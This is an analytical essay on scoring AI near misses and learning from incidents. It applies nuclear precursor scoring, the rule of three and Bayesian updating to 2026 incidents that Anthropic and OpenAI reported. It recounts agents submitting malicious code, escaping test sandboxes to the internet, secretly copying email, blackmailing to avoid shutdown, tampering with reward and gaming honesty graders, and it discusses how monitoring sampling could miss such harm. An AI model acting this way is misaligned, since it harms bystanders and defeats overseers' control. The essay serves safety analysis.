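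NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators must report certain events. A contractor screens out about 85% of the reports, and analysts examine the rest with a computer model of the plant, which combines the probabilities that equipment and crew will fail.

If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts calculate the probability that the disturbance would have led to core damage. They take what failed as given, but treat equipment that worked as if it could have failed. If a component was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while the component was unavailable.

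Suppose that a nuclear plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start, but the second works and no damage occurs (all figures here are invented). Core damage would have required the second generator to fail (a 2% chance), a steam-driven pump to fail as well (5%), and the crew not to restore power in time (20%). The probability of core damage was therefore 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. That probability is the event's score, even though the event caused no harm.

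The NRC calls an event a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least about one in a million, with a somewhat higher threshold for some disturbances. It calls an event important at one in 10,000 and significant at one in 1,000. In October 2024, a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open from its control-room switch, and NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) scored the condition at three in a million. These scores measure how dangerous an event was. They do not imply that anyone made a mistake, because the programme also counts equipment that was out of service for planned maintenance.

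Scoring also keeps a few serious events from being lost among many mild ones. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of the two contributed more than 60 times as much risk as each of the others. A simple count of near misses would have given all 74 equal weight, and a count of accidents would have included none of them.

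Space programmes have a similar problem when they record each mission only as a success or a failure. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* warns that a programme with several near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that had a single unusual failure.

### Scoring an AI near miss

An analyst could score the malicious code in AISI's incident the same way. The agent had already submitted the code, so that step is given. For serious harm to follow, the maintainer had to approve the code, users had to receive it before anyone removed it, and it had to do serious damage on their machines. The probabilities below are guesses chosen to show how wide the range is.

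| Further step | What the incident reveals | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer approves the code | One maintainer refused | 2% | 30% |
| Users receive it before its removal | Nothing, because nobody approved it | 20% | 70% |
| It seriously harms them | Nothing directly, though AISI has the code | 5% | 50% |
| **All three** | | **1 in 5,000** | **about 1 in 10** |

The two results differ by a factor of about 500. Nuclear analysts have decades of data on how often generators fail to start, but there are no comparable figures for how often maintainers accept malicious code from a persuasive AI agent. Researchers could measure this by sending deliberately flawed changes to projects that have agreed to receive them without knowing when. They could estimate the second probability from past attacks on public software, and the third by examining what the code does.

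Unlike a broken valve, an agent can also try again. If each attempt had a 5% chance of approval, ten independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. AISI's agent was already considering a new identity when its first approach met resistance. A realistic score would have to account for how many attempts the agent could make before someone stopped it, which depended largely on AISI's security alert.

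The ten runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. An analyst who multiplied probabilities as if each agent acted alone would underestimate the risk.

Even a good score would measure only the danger once an attack had begun. To estimate the overall risk, the analyst would also need to know how often agents start such attacks. AISI's runs don't supply that figure for ordinary use, because the institute had opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

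Better records would help. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone directing it to. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short standard record of such events, covering the agent's assignment and tools, the action that went beyond them, how someone detected and contained it, and its effects on others. An analyst could use this record to reconstruct what happened, but it would not include an estimate of how likely a worse outcome was or the basis for that estimate.

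### What a record without incidents can establish

If trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an incident, the chance of no incidents in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the incident rate. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Independent trials, no incidents | 95% upper bound on the incident rate |
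|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

After 1,000 trials without an incident, the true incident rate may be zero, but it may also be near 0.3%. At 0.3%, a million further uses would produce about 3,000 incidents.

AISI's runs show why a few runs without an incident are weak evidence that a model is safe. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The other five models shared the remaining 44, and none of them took an unsanctioned action. If AISI divided those runs about equally, each model had about nine. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, and a model with that rate would have about a 12% chance of completing nine independent runs without an incident. The five clean records are encouraging as a group, but they don't establish that any one of these models is safer than Mythos 5.

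The space shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, reported that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from managers. Twenty-four safe flights in a row had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right, and were almost certain if the managers were right, so the record gave hardly any reason to prefer the managers' estimate.

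The bound also covers only incidents that somebody would notice. If a company detects one harmful event in five, 1,000 uses without a detected incident give an upper bound of about 1.5%, five times the usual figure. The bound is also higher when many of the tests repeat the same scenarios. Suppose a company runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and whether the model misbehaves depends almost entirely on the scenario. The company has 1,000 clean runs but only about 20 independent trials, so the upper bound on the share of dangerous scenarios is about 14%.

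*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examines what testing can establish about a system's reliability. Some safety requirements, such as those for aircraft controls, allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

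They also asked what a clean record predicts. Suppose an engineer begins with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and the software then runs for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 clean hours, the engineer can be 50% confident of the next 1,000, but only 9% confident of the next 10,000.

An engineer can gain confidence from evidence other than testing, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof that the software does what it should. Littlewood and Strigini considered such evidence and concluded that it could not close so large a gap. Developers of large AI models have even less of this evidence, because they train a model's behaviour and cannot check it line by line against a specification.

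AI developers rarely state a target as strict as one failure in a billion hours, but they run agents so many times that they can also need very low failure rates. In the earlier example of 20,000 runs, keeping the overall chance of an escape below 5% required a risk per run of less than one in 390,000. To support that with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1.2 million independent runs without an escape.

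All of these calculations assume that past and future trials are alike. A new model may behave differently and find routes that its predecessor could not. An old model may also be used with new tools, by new users or for longer tasks. Suppose that an older model completed 1,000 runs safely and its successor has completed 30. The successor's own record gives an upper bound of about 9.5%. If the developer counts each old run as a tenth of a new one, the bound falls to about 2.3%, and if old runs count in full, it falls to about 0.3%. The data cannot determine the right weight, so the developer has to argue for one from what has changed between the models. AISI's experience with internet access is a reason to choose a low weight.

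### Updating on harmless and harmful releases

A company can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the outcome of one release should change its opinion of its release process. Suppose it initially considers the process equally likely to be sound or unsound. If the process is sound, a release causes no harm 99% of the time, and if it is unsound, 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that most releases cause no harm even when the process is unsound.

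Suppose 99% of releases from a sound process are harmless, compared with 90% from an unsound one, and the initial probability that the process is sound is 50%. One harmless release raises that probability to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. Ten independent harmless releases raise it from 50% to about 72%. A single harmful release lowers it from 50% to about 9%.

The difference comes from the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. A harmless release is 1.1 times as probable if the process is sound than if it is unsound, and a harmful release is ten times as probable if the process is unsound. It therefore takes about 24 harmless releases to offset one harmful one. If the company has ten harmless releases and then a harmful one, the harmful release should lower its confidence that the process is sound from 72% to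 about 21%.

A strong reaction to one bad release is therefore not always outcome bias. It can be justified if harm is much rarer under a sound process than under an unsound one. If the unsound process avoided harm 98% of the time, one harmful release would lower the probability of a sound process only to 33%, and ten harmless releases would raise it only to 53%. A company that reacts strongly to failures should be able to explain why they would be much rarer under a sound process.

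So far, the calculation treats every release without harm the same. Suppose the company separates near misses from uneventful releases and keeps the overall chances of harm unchanged.

| Result of one release | Chance if the process is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Probability that it is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Near miss | 4% | 30% | 12% |
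| Harm | 1% | 10% | 9% |

With these figures, a near miss is almost as bad a sign as actual harm. A company that recorded a near miss only as "no harm" would raise its confidence to 52% instead of lowering it to 12%. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made roughly this mistake when they rated the lucky manager like the successful one.

The table assumes that the company notices every near miss. If a sound process includes careful monitoring and an unsound one does not, the company must compare how often teams *record* near misses under each process. Teams with an unsound process that notice only one in eight of their near misses would record them in just under 4% of releases, about as often as teams with a sound process that notice all of theirs. A recorded near miss would then be almost no evidence of whether the process was sound, and a company that punished teams for reporting near misses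 would mostly be punishing those that monitor carefully.

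## How developers have revised their stated risk and their rules

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its filters against biological weapons had been off for tens of thousands of outside contractors for about eleven months. The company turned the filters on, corrected a risk rating it had published in February, and concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have other undiscovered faults.

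After an outcome, a developer can revise its explanation of what happened, its estimate of a risk, its confidence in its own methods, or its rules. It can change one of these without changing the others. For example, it can adopt a stricter rule without thinking the risk has grown, or admit that a test is unreliable and keep using it.

| What changed | Earlier position | What the company learned | New position |
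|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Anthropic said its models had attacked real companies because they believed, arguably reasonably, that they were in a simulation. | The models had discounted evidence to the contrary. | Anthropic also blames biased reasoning and recklessness. |
| Risk estimate | Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low". | Models attacked real targets during security tests. | Anthropic rates it "low". |
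| Confidence in methods | Anthropic's February report did not consider contractor platforms. | Filters there had been off for months. | Anthropic thinks similar unknown faults are more likely. |
| Rule | OpenAI collected several cases of misalignment before reporting them. | Reuters revealed a case that OpenAI had not announced. | OpenAI reports cases sooner, under a new framework. |

### The filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms

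Anthropic's Risk Reports assess how much danger its models pose and how well its safeguards work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the second report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering events up to 15 July. Anthropic first released models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many had not gone through any screening that could have stopped even less sophisticated attackers.

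A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters' blocking and logging. Without logs, Anthropic would have seen no alarms even if somebody had misused the models, so eleven months without an alarm were not evidence of safety.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read what people had written in the transcripts the company still held. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that the company can fix them. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

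The sample of 30 is the weak part of this check, and reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a modest job. If none of the 30 was concerning, up to about 9% of the 378, or about 34 transcripts, could still be. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff therefore mostly skipped the transcripts in which such an attacker would have been hardest to tell from an honest worker.

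Anthropic's better argument that little harm resulted is that most of the conversations were short, and it thinks meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks.

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low". Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed at that time as "low". The filters were already off in February, so the old rating relied on protection that was partly missing, and correcting it is not hindsight bias. The correction alone does not show that Anthropic was careless in February. It is fairer to criticize the report for omitting the contractor platforms, because Anthropic could have listed a route open to tens of thousands of people even without knowing that anything was wrong with it.

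### Why one hidden fault suggests others

Anthropic writes that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is sound for the same reason that a harmful release lowers confidence in a release process. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company is 80% sure its internal checks are thorough. Thorough checks would miss a gap like this one for eleven months 5% of the time, and patchy checks would miss it 50% of the time. Finding the gap after eleven months should lower the company's confidence that its checks are thorough from 80% to 29%. If the chance of another hidden gap is 10% with thorough checks and 60% with patchy ones, the company should raise its estimate of the chance that another gap exists from 20% to 46%.

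The actual danger fell when Anthropic turned the filters on, but the company should still have raised its estimate of the danger it had not yet found.

The inference would be weaker if Anthropic had found the gap through a new and much more thorough search, because such a search will find old faults even in a well-run company. But the August report describes other problems that Anthropic's monitoring did not find. In April, an outside tip led the company to contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

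A security blog's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes another case, in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff learned of the incident from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

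Turning the filters back on fixes one platform. To address the wider problem, Anthropic would have to look for every setting that can disable both a safeguard and the record showing that it is off. Other developers may have the same problem, and Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that they would check for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

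### From "very low" to "low"

The August report also raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in security tests. It says its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" to reflect uncertainty. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the main reason was AISI's July incident with Mythos 5, whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet reviewed.

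A developer can raise its risk estimate while standing by the arguments for a lower one, because the estimate also has to include the chance that those arguments are wrong. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's case separates misalignment the company knows about from unknown misalignment, which might appear in most situations or only in some. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm would get past the company's defences. Many of the arguments that these factors are small depend on the same claim, that current models probably can't hide misaligned reasoning and actions from Anthropic's oversight.

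Suppose a model would have to get past three defences to cause a catastrophe, and all three rely on the same claim. If the claim is true, each defence fails 10% of the time, so all three fail one time in 1,000. If it is false, each fails half the time, so all three fail one time in eight. These figures are invented, but they show that the estimated risk depends heavily on how confident the developer is in the shared claim.

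| Confidence in the claim | Chance that all three defences fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 1.3% |

A drop in confidence in the claim from 99% to 95% more than triples the risk, even though none of the detailed arguments has changed. At 95%, nearly nine-tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Anthropic was therefore right to raise its rating because of the incidents without first finding a flaw in a particular argument. The Hugging Face attack did weaken Anthropic's argument that models would not become severely misaligned unless somebody trained them to be, and Anthropic says it is now less confident of that.

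It is much harder to judge whether one step was enough, because a verbal scale hides the size of a change. If "very low" meant below one in 1,000, a rise from one in 1,100 to one in 900 would change the label, but a fifty-fold rise from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000 would not. The February report also called the corresponding threat "sabotage", while the August report calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings", so the two ratings may not cover exactly the same risk.

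The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that uncertainty alone justifies "low". He also points out that the total risk could not be rated below "low", because the report gives that rating to one part of it, misalignment that somebody causes on purpose. If he is right, Anthropic could not have used "very low" in August whatever the incidents had shown, so the new label is little evidence of how much the incidents changed Anthropic's view. A numerical range, even a wide one, would have shown the change.

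Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. Its 24-minute review described the section on misalignment as candid and largely faithful, but described part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. According to the review, senior people had argued on both sides about raising the rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said two deserved more detail than it had time for, and published the report anyway. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models, but these criticisms went against the company's interest.

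### Whether anyone would notice

Anthropic is reassured in part by never having observed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. This is evidence against such misalignment only if Anthropic would have noticed it. thezvi doubts that it would have, because Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

The extent of Anthropic's monitoring partly supports the doubt. Its monitors read all of the extended reasoning from the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the security incidents that led to the new rating fell into this second category. If a harmful episode consists of 100 exchanges and a monitor samples each independently at 0.2%, the chance that it reads at least one is about 18%, and it would still have to recognise the harm. At a sampling rate of 25%,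 it would almost certainly read several.

A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its August report, Anthropic rates that risk "low", but with less confidence than before, because models now score so well on its clearest tests that the tests no longer measure improvement.

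Anthropic had acted on a similar doubt before. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. This is a rare case of a developer saying in advance what would trigger a report and then publishing it.

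In July, OpenAI made a comparable admission about an internal model that had disproved a conjecture in geometry and could work alone for very long periods. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company reports that limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour its existing deployment evaluations had missed. Adding that behaviour to the tests would cover the known failure, but tests designed for shorter work may still miss what a model does over a much longer run.

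### Explanations with room for doubt

A developer's explanation of an incident affects which remedy it chooses, so its confidence in that explanation matters. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that after the software had reset an agent's context (the text it was working from), the agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email in secret. OpenAI was unusually tentative about the cause. The Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the behaviour "might be rooted in" training against prompt injection, "but [we] are uncertain". In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a model will read.

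If this explanation is right, a safety measure had a harmful side effect, and OpenAI would have to change the measure without making its models easier to hijack. If it is wrong, the same change would weaken a useful defence and leave the real cause in place. It is therefore better to admit the uncertainty than to announce a fix.

OpenAI could test the explanation by restarting the agent just after the reset, using versions of the model with and without that training. Such behaviour is probably rare, so the test would need many reruns. If the trained version wrote such scripts in 4 of 200 reruns and the other version in none, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time.

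Developers can also narrow down the cause of a failure by testing models from other companies. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. It found similar misbehaviour in models from across the industry, including its own Claude models, so a fault in one company's training could not fully explain it. In a follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four other failures in simulations, including covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. A model trained only to refuse blackmail could pass the original test and still fail in any of these ways.

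Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks, especially ones a model can solve only by cheating, contributed to its incidents. To test this, it trained a model on such tasks. The model attacked a simulated company and was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The experiment gives the explanation some support, though Anthropic adds that cheating in training is not the only cause of these incidents.

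### Pauses and what ended them

Anthropic changed some of its practices before its incidents. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic restarted from a version saved before the habit appeared and changed the tasks that had caused it.

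By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% for cheating, errors or other faults, and required each repaired task to pass a new review. This dealt with a wide class of faults. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings as false alarms, so some bad tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning.

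Also in April, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It did this because its models had become a more attractive target and its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. The move came before the July discoveries, although Anthropic described both in the same August post. Anthropic concedes that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

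After finding the incidents, Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped the riskier training environments for several weeks.

| Change | Does it go beyond the original fault? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers moved to security (April) | Yes, but it missed outside tests | Each team meets its exit criteria |
| Freeze on training tasks (April) | Yes, it covered many kinds of fault | Repaired tasks pass a new review |
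| Pause of outside security tests (summer) | Yes, it led to several new layers of protection | Partners commit to new practices |
| Pause of riskier training environments (summer) | Yes, it addresses escape attempts during training | Manual review or an updated monitor |

The original fault in the outside tests was an open internet connection. Anthropic now asks partners to do more than close it and check that it stays closed. They are also asked to have the model look for ways out before testing starts, confirm that every task has a solution, and monitor runs live. Prompts should contain instructions, such as not to use the internet, instead of statements that there is no internet. An instruction still applies if the isolation fails, but a statement that there is no internet would then be false and may give the model a reason to think that everything it sees is simulated.

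Anthropic deserves credit for naming conditions for restarting training, but it has not published the detailed criteria, so outsiders cannot check whether its teams met them. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August.

There is less evidence about OpenAI's pauses. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that on 25 September the company disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. The same day, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. In its lawsuit, California links the pause to an agent that escaped during training on 20 September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that the work had resumed by 1 October.

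The state is suing OpenAI and has a motive to make the pause look trivial. If its dates are right, OpenAI had time to close an escape route or add a monitor, but little time to change how a model tends to behave. A short pause can still be adequate if a company sets the conditions for restarting in advance. OpenAI does not appear to have published a restart condition that outsiders could check.

OpenAI had also paused some training in August, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model protects the people who would have used it, but it protects bystanders less because models can also cause harm during testing, as in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind that attack.

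The company's call for safety cases before frontier training comes closer to addressing that problem. Before training a model, a developer would have to argue that it could train and test the model safely. It would have no finished model to test, so the argument would depend on containment, monitoring and the behaviour of earlier models. The developer could also write down in advance which findings would defeat the argument.

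OpenAI has also changed how it reports misbehaviour. After the news about the German wiki, it said it was "past time" to define standards for such disclosures and promised a framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly count as either. The six reports of 16 September were the first under the new framework, according to Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

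A reporting rule covers every kind of incident, not just the wiki case. How much difference the rule has made is disputed. California claims that OpenAI had made public only 27 of at least 80 losses of control.

OpenAI's outside evaluators may help settle such disputes, but Inc. Russia reports limits on their access. Apollo Research, which will look for signs of sabotage, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons. An investigator restricted to an agreed list is less likely to find the kind of fault that Anthropic found on its contractor platforms, which its own risk assessors had not thought to include.

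### Rules that became looser

Developers have also relaxed their rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter protection if a model crossed a certain level of ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

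Version 3.0 replaced much of this on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for revising its rules. First, the levels of ability in those rules proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also unclear, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to put some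 of the strictest safeguards in place by itself, since a RAND report judged that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Only the first of these reasons concerns what Anthropic had learned about its models, and it does not clearly favour a looser rule. When test results don't show whether a model is dangerous, a company can act as if it is, and Anthropic says it did so in the ambiguous cases. The other two reasons concern the drawbacks of keeping the promise unilaterally. They may justify changing the promise, but they are not evidence that the danger is smaller, and Anthropic does not claim that they are. The company also considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

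Commentators are divided on the change. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Both views can be right, since an unrealistic promise may be worth replacing even though the people who trusted it lose something.

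In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. A company without any safety policy has the same freedom, so the clarification doesn't help outsiders predict when Anthropic would pause.

On 26 May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" relevant attackers, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger it cares about more closely. In August, Anthropic reported that its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The same finding might have met the old one. Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion about the change by assessing its models against both wordings for a while and publishing both results.

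thezvi accepts that a company must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise it will never dare to write a strict one. He wants a much higher bar for doing so when the company is about to run into the rule. Some of Anthropic's older changes, listed in its policy log (Anthropic (2026)), would have been worth testing against that standard. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days late, then extended the permitted interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed work of lower quality. Being three days late is a reason to allow some slack, but says little about whether six months is safe. In May 2025, the month in which it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

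Other changes added oversight. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers in the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth update in less than five months. Anthropic logs each change and has published marked-up comparisons for many of them, so outsiders can see what it altered. They have much less information about which rules will still apply when the next model is ready.

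## What wrong explanations do to later decisions, and what can correct them

A developer that mistakes good luck for skill keeps the weak safeguard that happened to hold and rewards the people who took the risk. If it instead mistakes bad luck for bad practice, it may throw out a sound procedure or prepare only for a repeat of the last failure. Both mistakes can last a long time because the decisions based on them often turn out well by chance.

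A wrong explanation also leads to the wrong remedy. According to the Indian Express, the right response to the 2026 incidents depends on their cause. Weak containment calls for stronger security, and badly specified goals call for better alignment. The case for slowing development becomes much stronger only if AI systems begin to defeat serious attempts to control them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had doubted that capable models would necessarily escape human control. They have revised some of their assumptions, partly because companies had implemented basic controls less well than the two had expected. They still don't think people are losing control of AI, since the agents were working on tasks people had given them.

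Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told the newspaper that companies describe AI as autonomous and surprising when harm is spectacular, and as a tool that somebody misused when harm is mundane. If she is right, a company's errors in explaining incidents will not average out, because both descriptions direct attention away from the company's own decisions.

### Repairing one fault and missing the next

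In July 2026, OpenAI closed the flaw its agents had used to reach the internet and resumed testing, and within about a day agents had reached it again. A correct repair can do little to prevent another escape if other flaws remain, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a test environment has five flaws that would each let an agent out, and agents have a 50% chance of finding each one in a week. The chance of an escape that week is about 97%. If staff find the flaw the agents used and confirm that they have closed it, four flaws remain, and the chance of an escape the following week is still about 94%.

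The staff made their mistake when they decided that the flaw was the cause, and they carried out every later step correctly. If they had asked why agents were looking for a way out, they might have changed the tasks or the training. If that change reduced the chance of finding each remaining flaw to 5%, the weekly chance of an escape would fall to about 19%. Without it, there is a 6% chance that agents find nothing in the week after the repair, and the staff would probably take that as proof that the repair had worked.

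On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber defence agency CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should check before a restart that their strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The environment in the invented example would pass this check, because a replay follows the route that staff have just closed.

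Other parts of the guidance are more useful against this error. They advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit flaws, and to investigate similar agents for parallel failures. The opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes a harder test, in which the revised controls must withstand a comparable challenge before a restart. For example, developers could give fresh agents an impossible task in a sealed copy of the environment and see whether they find another way out.

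Closing escape routes also does little to help a developer notice the next escape. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the labs locked their systems down quickly after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

### Discarding a sound procedure

The opposite error, abandoning a practice that worked, is harder to find in public records because companies rarely announce it. In a hypothetical case, a developer lets expert testers explore each update freely, then tries it on a small group of users, and still has to withdraw about 2% of updates. One of the withdrawn updates gives wrong medicine doses in one language, and the managers, under pressure to respond, replace the free exploration with a long checklist of questions about doses in 40 languages.

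The checklist catches that fault every time. But the testers no longer have time to look for anything else, and 5% of later updates need to be withdrawn. There is still a 60% chance that the next ten updates all go well, and the managers will then credit the checklist. They would need nearly 600 updates under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between withdrawal rates of 2% and 5%.

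If the developer had first recorded its estimate of a 2% chance of withdrawal for each update, it would have known that releasing 40 updates carried a 55% chance of at least one withdrawal, even if nothing was wrong with the procedure. It could then have added a few questions about doses and kept the free exploration.

In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March called the managers' mistake *superstitious learning*. It happens when people feel strongly that they have learned from experience but have misunderstood how their actions were connected to the results. It is especially likely when results depend mostly on something else, as when almost any routine seems to work in good times and fail in bad ones. AI developers are exposed to this mistake because their models become more capable every few months for many reasons at once, so whatever a team changed last will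 often seem to have helped.

### What studies of organisations have found

In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Early the next year, insulation struck Columbia. The shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died, and an inquiry recommended 29 changes. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai use this contrast in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) to introduce the question of whether organisations learn more from failure or from success.

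Madsen and Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, but they did not rule it out in other settings, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

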